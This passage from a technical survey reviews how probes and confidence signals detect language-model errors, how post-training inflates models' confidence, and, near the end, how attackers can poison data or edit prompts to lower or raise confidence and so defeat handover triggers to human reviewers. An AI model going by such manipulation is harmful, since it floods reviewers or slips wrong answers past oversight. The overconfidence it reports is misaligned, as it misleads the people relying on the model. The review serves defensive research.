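Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to give wrong answers high probabilities and right answers low ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far an answer's activations lie along that direction. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the best. The language model stays fixed during this process. Training it further, or training it against the probe, causes separate problems.

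Training a probe favours any direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the reason. Activations also contain information about the subject, the format of the prompt and the length of the text. If most wrong answers in the training set concern one subject, a direction that picks out that subject will look like an error detector. Testing the probe on held-out answers from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because wrong answers there are concentrated in the same subject.

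### A score that came mostly from the task

RAGTruth is a collection of answers that language models wrote from material in the prompt. The models answered questions about passages, summarised texts, and turned structured data into prose. Human annotators marked the answers that contain a hallucination, here meaning a statement the material does not support. One leading detector, ReDeEP, compares how much a model draws on the supplied material with how much it adds from memory. Its two versions reach AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75 on Llama-2 7B with the three tasks combined.

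Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined the tasks separately. They also tried a rule that ignores the answer and flags everything from the data-to-prose task:

| Llama-2 7B | Data to prose | Questions | Summaries | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers with a hallucination | 82% | 35% | 34% | 50% |
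| AUROC of ReDeEP | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| AUROC of the rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.712 |

For a score with only two values, AUROC is (1 + share of errors caught − false alarm rate) ÷ 2. With equal numbers of answers per task, the rule flags 54% of the hallucinations and 12% of the sound answers, for an AUROC of 0.71. This is close to ReDeEP's AUROC, even though the rule does not separate good answers from bad ones within any task.

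ReDeEP scores higher overall than on any single task because AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one. In this test, about three-quarters of those pairs contain answers from two different tasks, so a detector gains a lot by giving higher scores to the task with more errors. The activations make it easy to identify the task. The data-to-prose prompts contain JSON, a data format, and Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe that recognised these prompts perfectly from the activations. This does not prove that ReDeEP relies on the format, but the gap between its overall and single-task scores must come from differences between tasks.

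The detectors then failed on other data. Dubanowska and colleagues moved five of them, including ReDeEP and the linear probe, from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The detectors' AUROCs on SQuAD ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. Unlike a probe, ReDeEP does not learn weights from labels, but its settings need tuning. On a third dataset, Dolly, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth, both with Llama-3 8B.

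The linear probe's drop from 0.795 to 0.51 overstates the decline in these results. The probe never scored above 0.69 within a single task, so its performance was only modest to begin with.

### When the prompt contains the answer

A more basic fault in some test collections is that the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A probe therefore uses activations that the model computed with both answers in its context. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six collections, four of which have this fault. The comparison used Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods were also run on 11 other models.

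To measure how much this gives away, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a control that never runs the language model. It compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer. Some of their results, as AUROC:

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (words only) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
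| DRIFT (probe on several layers) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA (probe on one layer) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| The model's true-or-false judgement | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Token probabilities | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The first four collections have both answers in the prompt. On HaluEval, comparing words separates hallucinations from correct answers almost perfectly, so a probe's score of 0.96 there is no evidence that it detects anything about the model's uncertainty. This comparison alone cannot show that the probe uses the same cue. To test that, Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran DRIFT on HaluEval questions with answers the model wrote itself. Its AUROC fell to 0.62, which removes about three-quarters of its lead over guessing.

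Earlier high scores on such collections are therefore unreliable measures of error detection. But the leak does not explain every result, since many methods, including SAPLMA, did little better than chance on HaluEval even with both answers in the prompt.

On HaluBench, where models wrote their answers freely, both probes did well, with an average AUROC of 0.88 across the 12 models. But the paper gives conflicting scores for the control. In the text, the control is near 0.50 on collections without leaked answers, while the results table lists it at 0.77 on HaluBench. If the table is right, the wording of the answers explains a good part of the probes' success, and the activations add about 0.14. The RAGTruth scores conflict too. Every method is between 0.43 and 0.57 in the text, but the table lists one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The method at 0.78 measures how much the activations vary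 across ten sampled answers, and if its score is correct, at least one detector works on RAGTruth.

The probes also did poorly on collections they weren't trained on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of the six collections and tested it on the other five. The probe trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.725 on HaluBench, but none of the other 29 combinations scored above 0.61. Three other probes scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on HaluBench, so they tended to rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. A handover trigger based on such a probe would do worse than picking answers to hand over at random.

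The probe's size may contribute to poor performance on new domains. DRIFT uses 49,164 numbers per answer, and most of the datasets contain about 500 answers. With so many more weights than examples, many different sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly. Researchers penalise large weights to narrow the choice, but this favours simple solutions, which may not track whether an answer is wrong.

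### Is the probe at fault, or the model?

A probe can fail on new material in two ways. The activations may still separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but along a different direction from the one the probe learned. Or the separation may have weakened, so that no probe of that kind could find it. Training a new probe on the new material distinguishes the two cases. If the new probe works, the direction has changed and training on new labels will fix the problem. If it also does badly, more labels will not help much.

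Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran this test on ten models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took true and false statements, or questions paired with right and wrong answers, from four datasets. They changed the form but not the facts by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating the text into French or Spanish. They also negated statements, which swaps true and false. For each alteration, they trained new probes on altered statements and tested them on other statements altered in the same way.

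Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version of a statement was by its perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Higher perplexity means less familiar text. To check this measure, they counted how often phrases from the statements occur in the public training data of one model, OLMo. Statements with more common phrases had lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69).

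On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, a linear probe, a small neural network probe and Llama 3.1 8B's own true-or-false judgement each started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three declined as perplexity rose, even though both probes had been trained on altered statements. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as a slope, which was about −0.45 for the two probes and −0.64 for the true-or-false judgement. On MMLU questions, the neural network's slope was −1.76. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test, so lack of knowledge does not explain it.

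In earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues contrast this with their own result, in which probes trained on negated statements showed no drop in performance. The model still separated true from false, but the earlier probes had learned a direction that did not work under negation. Translation hardly changed perplexity, yet it hurt the new probes more than other alterations of similar perplexity did.

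There is good evidence that the representation of truth weakens in the Llama and OLMo models, but not for every model. For Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters, the neural-network probe's slope was −0.07 on simple statements and slightly positive, within the margin of error, on MMLU. A flat slope can mean that the representation is robust or that the probe worked poorly from the start. The second explanation seems likely for Gemma's linear probe, whose slopes were exactly zero on most collections, as they would be if it gave every statement the same score.

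The design may also exaggerate the decline. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so performance might have declined less with a different layer. Typing errors can damage a name or date that the truth of a statement depends on. And the statements came from a dataset, whereas an uncertainty signal has to detect errors in what the model itself writes.

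### Longer inputs

A change in prompt length is a practical example of a shift in which the activations remain usable but the probe fails. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes work in the same way as those that detect wrong answers. Most of them were trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The long test prompts surrounded a request with computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

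A probe computes a score for each token and then has to combine these scores into one. The choice of method made most of the difference:

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same training, but highest single scores in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
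| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores over every token can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 8 each, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 3.5 and the probe detects the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1, so the probe misses it. Using the highest token score avoids this, but longer harmless prompts then have more chances to cross the threshold by accident. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Averaging over short stretches of text is a compromise between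 the two methods.

An uncertainty signal for long answers has the same problem when one false claim sits in pages of correct text. For the probes, a better way of combining the scores fixed the problem without long training examples. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. They are still vulnerable to deliberate attack. The probe that averages over ten tokens missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

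### A ranking can survive when the threshold does not

A probe can rank inputs well on a new domain and still have a useless threshold there. Suppose the new domain adds the same list of numbers, d, to every activation. Each score before the logistic function then changes by w · d. If that change is 2, an answer that used to get a 30% probability of error now gets 76%. The answers within the new domain stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but many more of them now pass a 50% threshold for human review. Such an offset can also inflate a score pooled across domains, as on RAGTruth, when the domain with the higher probe scores also has more errors.

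A probe for video models shows how far a threshold can shift. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) studied models that answer questions about a video as it plays. Their probe predicts whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed for the answer. It does not predict whether the answer is right, but a system could use it to decide when to hold back an answer. They trained the probe on 693 videos from one source and applied it, unchanged, to 42 videos from OVO-Bench, an outside benchmark.

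The probe's AUROC on OVO-Bench was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. But with its old threshold, it classified the evidence as sufficient 99.3% of the time and was right in only 13.8% of cases. Resetting the threshold with eight labelled videos raised accuracy to 86.5%. A system that always classified the evidence as insufficient would have been right about 86% of the time, because the evidence was sufficient in only about one case in seven.

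Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found the same fault in probes that detect unanswerable questions. They tested a trigger that makes a model decline to answer when the probe's score exceeds 50%, using kinds of question absent from the probe's training. It made a Qwen model and a Granite model decline 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the questions from a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable ones, although half the items in each set were answerable. The probes still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Across four models, a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure produced the right behaviour 5 to 9 percentage points more often than the trigger did.

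### Where probes do carry over

The best results on unfamiliar material come from probes that score individual tokens. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long factual answers about many subjects. A second model then searched the web for every name, date and citation in the answers and labelled each as supported or not. The researchers trained probes on these labels to score every token as the model writes it. Each name, date or citation gets the highest score among its tokens.

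| AUROC, Llama-3.3-70B | Long factual answers | Trivia | Medical answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the probe's training? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.810 | 0.604 | 0.793 |

The probe did as well on medical answers as on the long answers it was trained on. Mathematics is a harder test because the solutions contain no names or citations to check. Part of the probe's success in mathematics may come from the length of the solutions. A solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions tend to score higher, and models tend to write longer solutions to problems they get wrong. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe did no better than semantic entropy in mathematics (0.845 versus 0.852).

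The probes also worked on text by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models and tested it on what the other four had written. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. The probes in these tests also adjusted the underlying model slightly, which raises accuracy. Each probe stayed with its own model, which processed the other models' text as input. The probe was therefore acting more like a fact-checker using information stored in its own model than like a measure of the writing model's uncertainty. Consistent with this, probes on larger models were better at checking text from all the models.

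Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long answers, while the gap in the other direction was less than 0.05. Accuracy is also still too low for many uses. On long answers, the best probes caught about 70% of the fabricated items at a 10% false alarm rate. The labels are imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling model found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

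Detectors seem to work almost as well when the instructions change. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again under different prompts. One prompt told the model to be truthful, another imitated a hesitant user, and a third described a student who only needs to pass a test. The models got between 3% and 14% of the questions wrong. Different prompts caused errors on largely different questions, yet when a probe trained on the errors from one prompt was used to detect those from another, its performance fell by less than 5%. In each case, the model and the collection of questions stayed the same.

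For unanswerable questions, transfer depends on why the question has no answer. Kamiński and colleagues tested six models on three kinds, with two datasets for each kind:

| Why the question has no answer | Example | AUROC on the other dataset of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves something out | A mathematics problem without a necessary quantity | 0.77–0.97 |
| The passage leaves something out | A text that does not mention the fact asked for | 0.77–0.90 |
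| Nobody knows | "Did we invent math or discover it?" | Unclear, because the wording gives the label away |

On the third kind, a simple classifier that counts words reached an AUROC of 0.94, so a probe's success there reveals little. Transfer between kinds was erratic. Between mathematics and SQuAD, AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 depending on the model and the direction of transfer, and it also changed with the choice of layer.

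The same probes performed poorly in conversations where the user supplies the details of a task one message at a time. At the layers where they had worked best, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models tested, and they usually classified the information as complete one or two messages too early. New probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93. By the test that Haller and colleagues used, this improvement would suggest that the fault was in the old probes, not the model. But a classifier that counted the words in the user's messages reached 0.91, so a good result after retraining does not show that the activations provide any information beyond what is in the text.

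In most successful transfers, the kind of error and the form of the text stayed the same while something else changed, such as the instructions, the subject or the model that wrote the text. Detectors did worse when the form changed from short answers to long ones, or from single questions to conversations. The mathematics result of Obeso and colleagues is the main exception.

Varied training data probably helps as well. Ben-Ami and colleagues trained one probe on several groups of video datasets and tested it on a group they had left out. On average, it kept 92% of the AUROC of a probe trained on that group. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 labelled answers covering a wide range of subjects, roughly 50 times as many answers as most collections in *PARALLAX* contain. Their labels also mark the exact words that are wrong, so it is unclear how much of their success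 comes from the variety of the data, its quantity or the precision of the labels.

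## How do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's confidence?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more probable. This post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, but it also changes the probabilities that many uncertainty signals rely on.

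### Why a text predictor tends to be calibrated

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token and receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains why this penalty favours calibration. The average penalty equals a constant plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, so it is lowest when the two match.

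Suppose the text contains many multiple-choice questions that the model cannot tell apart. The answer is B in 70% of them and C in the rest. If the model gives B probability p and C probability 1 − p, the average penalty is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). That comes to 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. The penalty is lowest at p = 0.7, so training settles there, and the model is 70% confident in B, which is correct 70% of the time.

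Multiple-choice questions suit this mechanism because the answer is a single letter, so uncertainty about wording doesn't interfere. The argument applies only to questions that resemble the training text.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains the best-known before-and-after comparison. On part of MMLU, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

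### Six open models before and after

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on six newer models, also with MMLU, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies.

| Model | ECE before post-training | ECE after, plain prompt | ECE after, chat template |
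|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average error rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with the plain prompt and to 0.220 with the template, so the training did most of the damage and the chat format added a little. Accuracy improved by about 5 points over the same steps. In each family, the larger model's calibration error rose by about half as much as the smaller one's, or less. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case: with an accuracy of 58%, an error of 0.42 means nearly full confidence in almost every answer. (The paper describes scoring the confidence in all four options, but an error this large fits only a score for the top one.)

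The problem remained when the models were asked for their confidence. The average error rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for the true-or-false judgement and from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages. However, these figures cover all four options, three of which are always wrong, so overconfidence raises them sharply.

None of this shows that the models got worse at giving wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones. In the Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested, post-training usually improved this ranking, even though it worsened the calibration of token probabilities. A new confidence threshold can compensate for that kind of miscalibration. Whether training preserves the ranking more generally depends partly on what causes the overconfidence, and researchers have proposed several causes.

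### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not the responses are correct. Training on those scores therefore rewards the language model for expressing more confidence, even if nobody intended that.

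This explanation fits verbal confidence best, because a reward model scores the text of a response without access to the token probabilities. It can't be the full explanation, since overconfidence also grows under reinforcement learning without a reward model.

### Preference training that pushes one answer towards certainty

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who attribute the problem to "preference collapse". A model optimised for human preferences comes to neglect alternative answers that may be correct and concentrates its probability on one option.

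The mathematics of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that needs no separate reward model, shows how a mild preference can have this effect. Each training example contains a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. Let r(y) be the probability of an answer now, divided by its probability before training. DPO estimates the chance that people prefer w as

σ(β × ln[r(w) ÷ r(l)])

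where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that the developer chooses. Training adjusts the model until this estimate matches the preferences in the data.

Suppose people prefer w in only 60% of comparisons. With β = 0.05, the value Xie and colleagues used, the estimate reaches 0.6 when r(w) is about 3,300 times r(l). If w and l were the only options and started out equally probable, w's probability would then be 99.97%. With β = 1, it would be 60%. Training usually stops long before it reaches this limit, but small values of β push the model strongly toward such extreme probabilities.

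### Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. On two-choice questions where B is right 70% of the time, a model that answers B with probability p earns an average reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which equals 0.3 + 0.4p. The reward keeps rising as the model becomes more certain of B, up to p = 1, whereas the pre-training penalty is lowest at p = 0.7.

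GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, moves the model in that direction one group of responses at a time. The model writes several responses to a question, and each receives a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable. These adjustments stop only when the sampled responses to that question are all right or all wrong.

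In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that overconfidence is built into this objective. The expected accuracy on a question is the total probability the model gives to all correct responses. They claim in their first proposition that, unless training also rewards variety, every optimal model puts a probability of 1 on a single correct response. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses also earns the full reward. They do show that the objective gives no reason to keep any probability on an alternative that is less likely to be right.

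Full confidence is justified on a question that the model always gets right. However, Ma and colleagues expect near-certainty to spread to similar questions, because a model's probabilities change gradually with its input. Changing a single number in a question can make the old answer wrong. Agreement across samples would also become a less reliable sign of correctness, because a model that concentrates on one response repeats its errors.

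Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that, in an overconfident model, training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. They assume that correct responses have higher confidence than wrong ones, so training that makes correct responses more probable raises average confidence, which is already too high. However, the proof holds accuracy fixed, while the same training raises it. If training moves 10 percentage points of probability from wrong to correct responses on a question, accuracy rises by 10 points, and average confidence rises by at most 10 points if each response keeps its confidence score. The gap between confidence and accuracy on that question therefore cannot widen, so the proof does not explain the overconfidence by itself.

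Their experiment trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of competition problems. The table gives averages over the five sets, recalculated here because two of the paper's averages do not match its results for the individual sets.

| | Token probabilities: before / after | Verbal confidence: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% / 60.4% | 46.4% / 57.4% |
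| ECE | 0.311 / 0.263 | 0.435 / 0.372 |
| Error in overconfident groups | 0.312 / 0.362 | 0.426 / 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.776 / 0.749 | 0.609 / 0.532 |

During training, average confidence on one of the sets rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overall calibration error still fell, because accuracy rose by 11 points. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but that product would be far smaller for a long solution, so these figures are probably averages per token.

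The evidence for growing overconfidence is in the third row, which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. By the paper's definition, this figure could never exceed the ECE, but it does, so it is presumably an average over the overconfident groups alone. If so, token probabilities became more inflated where they were already too high, while verbal confidence became less inflated.

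AUROC matters more for a handover trigger. Token probabilities ranked errors nearly as well after training as before, while verbal confidence, which already ranked them poorly, fell almost to chance. In a separate programming test, token probabilities ranked errors better after GRPO on all three test sets, with AUROC rising from 0.659 to 0.788 on one. RLVR therefore does not always damage ranking, even when it makes the scores more extreme.

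### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose another cause, which depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same answer in either the model's or the user's turn of a conversation, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for every option of each MMLU question, so the model had not necessarily chosen the answer attributed to it.

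The six models gave higher confidence to answers that appeared in their own turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the true-or-false judgement, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for labels from "very low" to "very high". On stated percentages, the difference was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared in school mathematics, in questions about common misconceptions and in MMLU questions without listed options.

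Deference to the user would produce the opposite result. But the wording of the prompts may explain part of the effect, because when the researchers asked for a stated percentage, they referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

The study recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence. This requires nothing beyond the confidence question itself, and it lowered calibration error in nearly every test. But almost any reduction in confidence would have lowered the error, because confidence was too high to begin with. The four options of a question exclude one another, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. The study reports no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the change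 helps a trigger separate wrong answers from right ones.

### Three kinds of training on the same data

Developers usually apply several training methods in sequence, which makes it hard to tell what each one does. Xie and colleagues separated them by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 further steps with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. All three methods used the same training data, 5,000 examples from each of seven sources. The tests covered news topics, reading questions, common sense, school mathematics and trivia.

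For tasks with fixed options, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
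| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO both reduced calibration error, largely because accuracy rose, while ranking stayed level under GRPO and got slightly worse under DPO. Supervised fine-tuning clearly improved both calibration and ranking. The paper's abstract describes GRPO and DPO as having degraded the reliability of confidence, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Because the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, the experiment shows that later supervised fine-tuning can restore calibration, but not how the three methods would change a base model.

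The starting model's poor calibration is easier to see when its answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence. On trivia questions, average confidence rose from 0.23 in the third-lowest group to 0.98 in the fourth, while accuracy rose only from 24% to 34%. On yes-or-no reading questions, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, but accuracy in those groups ranged from 65% to 99.7%. The order of the scores therefore still held information about accuracy that rounding to three decimal places hid.

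When a model's confidence scores cluster at the extremes, moving a threshold between them barely changes how often a system acts on low confidence. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever confidence falls below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. If the system sent low-confidence questions to a person instead, the operator could use the fine-tuned model's threshold to set almost any workload for that person.

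The repair depended on the training data. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers used correct answers that the model had written itself. When they used the original solutions to the mathematics problems instead, the model's accuracy on those problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. The data also included answers labelled right or wrong, which taught the model the yes-or-no judgement directly.

The comparison has other limits. It used one small model and tested it on the same kinds of task it had trained on, so the restored calibration might not carry over to new subjects. It also used an easy version of preference training, in which the rejected answer for mathematics and trivia was always blank.

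### Does the model lose the information, or stop using it?

If post-training erases the difference between right and wrong answers inside the model, no signal can recover it, but a probe might still work if post-training only changes how the model turns its internal state into an answer. Ma and colleagues favour the first view. Their classifier for predicting errors after GRPO reached an average AUROC of only 0.575, from which they infer that RLVR distorts the internal representation. But the classifier used statistics of the generated tokens, not activations, so its result is weak evidence about what the model represents.

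In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested the question more directly on six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Linear probes on the activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the two kinds in the wrong order. On average, post-training made the answers worse, lowering d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two classes, by 0.34. Near chance, that corresponds to a drop of about 0.09 in AUROC.

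Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. So in both tasks the information was present, and post-training mainly changed how the models used it. In the two models with versions released after each stage, the authorship judgements changed during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

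Laubrock then fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added examples that correctly judged who had written a news text. The added examples improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, making them less accurate than guessing.

These experiments used texts that the model reads, not answers that it writes. They make it plausible that a probe can recover information missing from a post-trained model's stated confidence, but they do not test this directly. Finding a good probe for each version of the model also does not show that one probe works on both, so an operator would need to recheck the probe after every round of training.

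### What is known about current models

Few developers publish the figures that would show how far this applies to their largest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each model, the reports gave results on dozens of tests but no measure of calibration, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-4. Developers could easily add one, because the standard measures need only a confidence score for each answer and whether it was correct, and most existing tests already supply both.

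*Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results on abstention, where a model declines to answer. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in recalling facts but 15th on a measure of how often models admit ignorance instead of answering wrongly.

In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. This could happen if the model answers at a lower level of confidence, even if its confidence separates correct from incorrect answers as well as before. The result therefore does not show that the model has become worse at recognising its errors. Training may encourage models to answer more often, since many tests score "I don't know" the same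 as a wrong answer.

The evidence on calibration for the latest version, Mythos 5.2, is qualitative. After a biology exercise, Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). It overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, so the finding probably applies to it too.

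The experiments on small open models are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training, as the six open models did, and GPT-5.2 was more confident in answers presented as its own. But the effects were smaller in the larger model of all three open families, and outsiders cannot inspect commercial developers' training recipes. The ranking improved in one of mathematics and programming and worsened in the other. An operator who changes model versions therefore has to measure the error rate and the ranking again, on questions from the system's actual use, before relying on the old threshold.

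## Can an adversary raise or lower a model's confidence?

An attacker who controls part of a model's input can try to push its confidence down or up. When confidence falls, a handover trigger sends correct answers to the human, and when it rises, the trigger releases wrong ones. The table adds these two extremes to the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong:

| | Sent to the human | False alarms | Missed handovers |
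|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 240 | 80 | 40 |
| All confidence below the threshold | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| All confidence above the threshold | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Someone who wants to disrupt a service has a reason to lower the model's confidence, because the reviewers then have far more to read. Raising it would help someone who submits a forged payslip for automatic loan approval, and who only has to succeed once.

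An attack can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, raised and lowered classifiers' confidence with a small number of queries while keeping the predicted labels the same. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, showed that poisoned training data can raise a language model's uncertainty without changing its top answer.

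For most published attacks on verbal confidence, researchers have measured only how far confidence can be lowered. The results therefore provide more evidence about low confidence in correct answers than about high confidence in wrong ones.

### Lowering the confidence a model states

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, mainly attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. They drew 200 questions from each of three collections: medical exam questions, questions about common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. They obtained the models' stated confidence in one of four ways: alongside the answer, after step-by-step reasoning, separately for each reasoning step, or as an average over several samples.

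Some of the attacks made small edits to the wording, such as synonyms, typing errors and missing words. Others added a string of words to the model's instructions. Some average results:

| Alteration | Model | Fall in average confidence (points) | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
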